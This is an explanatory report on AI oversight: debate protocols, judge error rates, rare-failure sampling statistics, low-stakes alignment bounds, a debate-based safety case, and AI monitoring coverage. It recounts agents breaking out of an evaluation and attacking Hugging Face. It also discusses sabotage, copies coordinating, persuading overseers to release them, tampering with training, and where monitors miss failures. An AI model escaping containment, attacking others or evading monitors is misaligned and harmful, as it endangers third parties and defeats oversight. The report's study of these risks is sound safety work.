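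The fraction ε also has no meaning until the developer decides whether it refers to the natural distribution (the questions that people normally face) or the induced distribution (the questions that trained debaters put to the judge). People might be wrong on only 1% of natural questions, but if the debaters bring them mostly strange questions from that 1%, the low error rate gives no protection.

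A developer can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but must still assume the error rate on it. That rate may change as training continues, much as a judge's error rate changes when a system learns to exploit the judge.

A broad distribution can also give the opponent too much power. If the opponent may overwrite 1% of the answers about 99 papers, it can change only one, which is not enough to overturn a majority of 66. If it may overwrite 1% of the answers to a million different questions, it can change 10,000, including all 99 that matter in this debate. A correct proposer might then lose unless it can prove its claim without relying on people.

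Another objection is that nobody can measure ε for hard questions, because there are no correct answers to compare with. Irving replies that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers, which gives some evidence about the error rate if the developer knows the distribution. Otherwise, the developer could raise the assumed ε until the protocol starts to block useful work, then lower it slightly. He admits that this option isn't amazing. It finds the largest error rate that the developer can guard against without blocking useful work, which may still be lower than the real one.

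### What experiments show about judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes mixed results from earlier experiments. Debate helped when judges couldn't see a text that the debaters could quote, but gains were smaller when weaker models judged stronger ones on tasks such as maths, coding and logic.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested the second setting on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In consultancy, only the proposer defended the answer. In debate, a second copy of the strong model also examined the answer and agreed or disagreed with it. The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to verdicts on correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its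 own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

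In one success, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given sum. It rejected only sums below *n*, the number of nodes, although the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without the critic, the judge had tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. When the critic gave the correct minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a sum of 3, saw that the sum had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

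In one failure, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that the code didn't contain. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims against the code.

On the three pairings that improved, showing these judges only the critic's first message worked as well as showing them the full exchange, and the two formats gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Later rounds might still be useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not test. Their explanation of why debate works is tentative because they tested only five pairings, and one of the gains shrank when they simplified the judge's instructions. The judges could also read each problem and answer in full, so the experiment doesn't show whether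 judges could rely on an objection instead of reading a very long argument.

Human judges have improved more modestly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single consultant. The gains from debate were similar for people with mainstream and sceptical views. An accuracy of 70% is still far from what Barnes argues experiments should aim for, which is very high reliability with well-trained judges who engage deeply, rather than a statistically significant gain over a baseline.

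*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges correct their judgements but did not help weaker AI judges do so. The human participants included roughly equal numbers of people with well-founded and mistaken prior beliefs. The finding about weaker models fits the two pairings above in which the judge often failed to check the critic's claims, though the stronger judges there did benefit. Developers who test a debate protocol with cheap, weaker models as judges may therefore underestimate how well it works with people.

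They may also overlook weaknesses that are specific to people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges when the correct answer is known. The researchers first tried the tricks on a judging model and kept only the debates in which the tricks shifted its verdict towards the favoured side. Selecting debates this way works for testing whether rhetoric can mislead people, but not for estimating how often it would do so in ordinary debates.

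## Rare failures and how much is at stake

Most of the results so far concern averages, such as a pass rate, a gradient or the reward for honesty over many debates. But a system can do well on average and still cause great harm with a single output. Suppose one coding system makes an error in 1% of its changes, and each error costs $10 to fix. A second system makes one error in a million changes, but that error destroys data worth $100,000. Errors cost an average of $0.10 per change in both systems. A random sample of 10,000 changes from the first system will contain about 100 errors. A sample of the same size from the second has a 99% chance of containing none, so the developer may conclude that the system is flawless.

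### The chance of seeing a failure

Let a failure occur in a share *q* of outputs. One random judgement misses it with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* independent judgements all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*qn*).

For this to be 95%, *qn* has to equal ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A developer therefore needs about 3/*q* judgements, or 30,000 for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

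The table assumes that a system produces a million outputs and that the judge recognises every failure.

| Failures in the million | Chance of seeing one when judging 1% | Judgements for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 29,500 |
| 10 | 10% | 259,000 |
| 1 | 1% | 950,000 |

If there is only one failure, such as one wrong step in a long argument, the chance that the sample includes it equals the fraction of items judged. The 3/*q* rule gives too high a figure in the last two rows because the sample is a large share of the pool.

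If 10,000 random judgements reveal no failure, the same rule means that a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow about 300 failures in the million.

Judges who overlook failures make this worse. If they recognise only 10% of subtle failures, seeing a one-in-10,000 failure takes 300,000 judgements instead of 30,000. False alarms also add work, because somebody has to tell them apart from the few real failures.

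### Learning from few labels on any sequence

A small sample is enough to perform well on average, even under very weak assumptions. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies how well a forecaster can do when it can request the right answer only a limited number of times and the data need not follow any stable pattern.

Suppose a developer has *N* = 100 automatic filters that predict whether a code change is faulty, and must choose which filter to follow on each of *n* = 1,000,000 changes. An expert's verdict on a change shows which filters were right about it, but the expert can judge only *m* = 10,000 changes. Regret here is the number of errors the developer makes minus the number made by the filter that makes the fewest errors over the whole sequence.

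1. Every filter starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each change, the developer picks a filter at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it.
3. The developer then asks for the expert's verdict with probability *m*/*n*, here 1%.
4. If the expert judges the change, the developer multiplies the weight of every filter that was wrong by e^(−*gn*/*m*), where *g* is a step size. Otherwise the weights stay the same.

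Multiplying by *n*/*m* in the last step is inverse-probability weighting, which makes each filter's estimated number of errors right on average. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games*, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi published in 2006, shows that the expected regret is at most

*gn*²/(2*m*) + (ln *N*)/*g*.

As with SGD, large steps let in more noise and small steps slow learning. The best step size makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of

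*n*√(2 ln *N*/*m*).

In the example, each error the expert reveals reduces a filter's weight by about 3%, and the bound is 30,300 extra errors, or 3.0% of the changes. If the expert judged all million changes, the bound would fall to 3,030, so a hundred times as many judgements reduce it only tenfold. Like the standard error of a pass rate, the bound per change depends on the number of judgements, not the size of the pool. No method can do much better in general. With just two filters and 10,000 judgements, every method makes at least 1,400 extra errors on some sequence of a million changes.

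The developer has to choose at random which changes the expert judges. Suppose the expert judges every hundredth change, and one filter is right on exactly those changes and wrong on all the others. The developer will follow it and make 990,000 errors. If the expert judges a random 1% instead, about 99% of the verdicts will contradict this filter. Likewise, a system that can tell which outputs people will check could behave well on those alone, so the method draws the random number only after the output exists.

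Some sequences are easier than the worst case. In simulations with 225 predictors and 50,000 rounds, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found that a method which adjusts how often it collects labels had only slightly higher regret than one that used every label.

The guarantee covers only the expected number of errors. The bound that holds with 95% probability is much weaker, at about 22% of the changes in the example. The guarantee is also relative to the best of the 100 filters, which may itself be poor. If the expert has a blind spot, the developer will come to favour filters that share it.

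Most importantly, the bound assumes that no error does more than 1 unit of harm. If one kind of error does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary ones, the bound grows to the equivalent of 30 million ordinary errors. That is more harm than an ordinary error in every one of the million changes would do, so the bound is useless.

### When average performance is enough

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls the stakes low if any small number of decisions matters very little. A guarantee about averages is then enough, because only the system's average behaviour matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people does not meet this condition.

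Christiano also gives a formal version. Let *ρ* be the most that a single decision can cost, assuming that all later decisions are good. Let *k* be the latency, the number of decisions between an event and the first decision by a system that has trained on it. The goal is that over *T* decisions, the total shortfall compared with a system that does what its overseers want is at most of order

*ρk*√*T*.

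If each of a million decisions can cost at most $10, the worst possible total is $10 million. Ignoring constants, the bound is $100,000 at a latency of 10 decisions and $1 million at a latency of 100. At a latency of 1,000, the bound is uninformative because it equals the worst possible total.

The proof replaces the good system's decisions with the real system's one at a time and adds up the loss from each replacement. Training can then reduce each loss separately. Training needs feedback that is right on average, which a weighted random sample can provide. Judging only 1% of decisions makes the bound about ten times larger, as in label-efficient prediction.

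Continued training also helps the system adapt to new kinds of tasks. It may handle them badly for a while, but if the stakes are low, its mistakes while adapting do little harm in total. The √*T* rate is proven only for convex losses. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks, compared with the best system that training could realistically find, but his argument is heuristic.

### The condition in a safety case

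In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on Christiano's condition to claim that the deployment can tolerate some errors.

In the sketch, an AI agent does research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The developers use debate to evaluate every answer and action, and they retrain the system every *k* steps. A model that imitates human judges decides the debates, so humans judge only a sample even though all of the agent's outputs are evaluated.

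Continued training is supposed to keep the agent's error rate below some level *ε*. Nobody knows which errors the judges will miss, so the sketch assumes that each one does as much harm as possible. It then argues that serious sabotage would take at least *Z* bad actions, and that the agent is very unlikely to take that many before the reset.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per period with an error rate of 1%, so it makes 10 errors on average. If sabotage requires 30 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 2 in 10 million. If sabotage requires only one, the chance is over 99.99% at the same error rate. A low error rate therefore doesn't show that the agent is safe without a separate argument about what each action can do. *Z*, the number of bad actions that sabotage requires, may also fall over time, because continued training can make the agent capable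 of actions that do more harm.

### Harm that is late, correlated or fast

Harm may appear long after the action that caused it. If an agent plants a vulnerability that somebody exploits a year later, feedback based on the outcome arrives a year after the action. Christiano acknowledges that feedback on some decisions may take years. He replies that judges should evaluate a decision by its expected consequences, given what they know at the time. Judges can then reach a verdict sooner, but the verdict depends on their foresight. He also describes a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps. Things could still go badly wrong there if people don't understand the steps, and judging more of them wouldn't help.

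Errors may also occur together. If the agent in the example behaves perfectly in 99% of periods and takes only bad actions in the rest, its error rate is still 1%. But the chance of at least 30 bad actions in a period rises from 2 in 10 million to 1%. The sketch relies on resets to prevent coordination between periods, but notes that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

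In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how agents found an unsanctioned message board and joined the attack. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. A calculation that treated them as 1,200 independent systems would have put the probability of this near zero.

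Clustered errors are easier to find, which partly offsets the risk they pose. If reviewers check a random 1% of actions, they have a 26% chance of seeing at least one bad action when there are 30, and are almost certain to see one when there are 1,000. They still have to recognise the bad action and respond in time.

OpenAI had enough time to respond before its agents' main attack on Hugging Face, although acting in time can be hard when behaviour changes quickly. A monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, but it failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. The alert came eleven days before the main attack, so the failure was in the response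 rather than in detection.

Faster feedback reduces latency, but Christiano's bound depends on the number of decisions, not the time. A thousand agents that each act every ten seconds take 180,000 actions in half an hour.

Commenting on an online version of the sketch, a critic argued that the AI systems would persuade people to let them out. In reply, UK AISI conceded that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the argument, and added that the agent might also interfere with its own continued training. UK AISI called the low-stakes claim a stop-gap, since the team ultimately wants to cover high-stakes settings.

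For those settings, the sketch suggests judging candidate actions before the agent takes any. Theory supports getting verdicts early. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a learner that can sometimes find out the best action before it acts. With 100 candidates and 100,000 queries in a million rounds, the learner's regret bound is about 920, compared with 9,600 for the standard method given the same number of labels after acting. But 90% of the actions still go ahead unjudged, so this doesn't protect against a single disastrous one.

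### Three ways to find more failures

A developer who can't tolerate rare failures has to find more of them for the same money. Suppose a million outputs contain 100 failures, a human judgement costs $5 and the budget is $50,000. That budget pays for 10,000 judgements, and a random sample of 10,000 outputs contains one failure on average.

The developer can instead oversample suspicious outputs. Suppose 5% of outputs belong to a risky category that contains 60% of the failures. With 8,000 judgements on this category and 2,000 on the rest, the developer would find 9.7 failures on average, and could still use inverse-probability weighting to estimate the failure rate without bias.

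OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, shows how useful such categories can be. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they could reason for longer. A reviewer could have used both facts to choose which runs to read, although OpenAI established them only afterwards.

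The other option is to have a model judge every output while people judge a sample. At $0.01 per output, the model costs $10,000, which leaves enough for 8,000 human judgements. If the model catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good outputs, people would review all 5,090 flagged outputs and 2,910 random unflagged ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged outputs would be real failures.

| Use of $50,000 | Failures found out of 100 | Failures found if the category or model misses them all |
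|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1 | 1 |
| Oversampling a risky category | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| Model judges everything, people judge a sample | 90 | 0.3 |

Each figure is also the percentage chance of finding one particular failure. Having a model judge everything is by far the best option if the model recognises the failures, but worse than random sampling if it recognises none of them. If the model's verdicts also serve as rewards, training can push the system towards the kinds of failure the model misses.

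The human sample is too small to rule this out. Even if all 2,910 unflagged outputs turn out to be good, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% by the 3/*q* rule, or about 1,000 missed failures in the million. Correcting the model's verdicts with human labels has the same limitation, because the labelled sample rarely contains a failure that the model missed.

Measuring how often the model misses failures requires known failures. If a developer plants 300 of them and the model misses 30, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The estimate is only useful if natural failures resemble the planted ones.

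Testers can also search for inputs that provoke failures. If they find a type of task where a one-in-10,000 failure occurs 1% of the time, they need only 300 judgements, or $1,500, for a 95% chance of seeing it. The search itself also takes time and skill. Searching is especially useful for training, because the developer can include provoked failures in every update. With 100 random judgements per update, such a failure would appear in only about one update in a hundred. However, a search that finds nothing can't establish how rare the failure is, since the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

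### Full coverage in practice

In its August 2026 report, OpenAI sets the goal of having models monitor all workloads in which a model is connected to tools. The monitoring models examine the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or sabotage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also plans continuous automated searches for security weaknesses. It describes its investment in monitoring as significantly more computing power but gives no figure in the report, so the cost per output is unknown.

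Monitoring can cover nearly all of one kind of work and still miss failures in another. IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly in unusual set-ups. But according to OpenAI's report, monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads, and the July attack began in a research evaluation.

IT Brief UK also reports that, to protect privacy, people at OpenAI see only the interactions that the monitor flags as problematic. If they never see a random sample of the others, they can't estimate how many problematic interactions the monitor misses in ordinary use.

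OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, so the estimate is weak evidence that the monitors would detect a new kind of failure.
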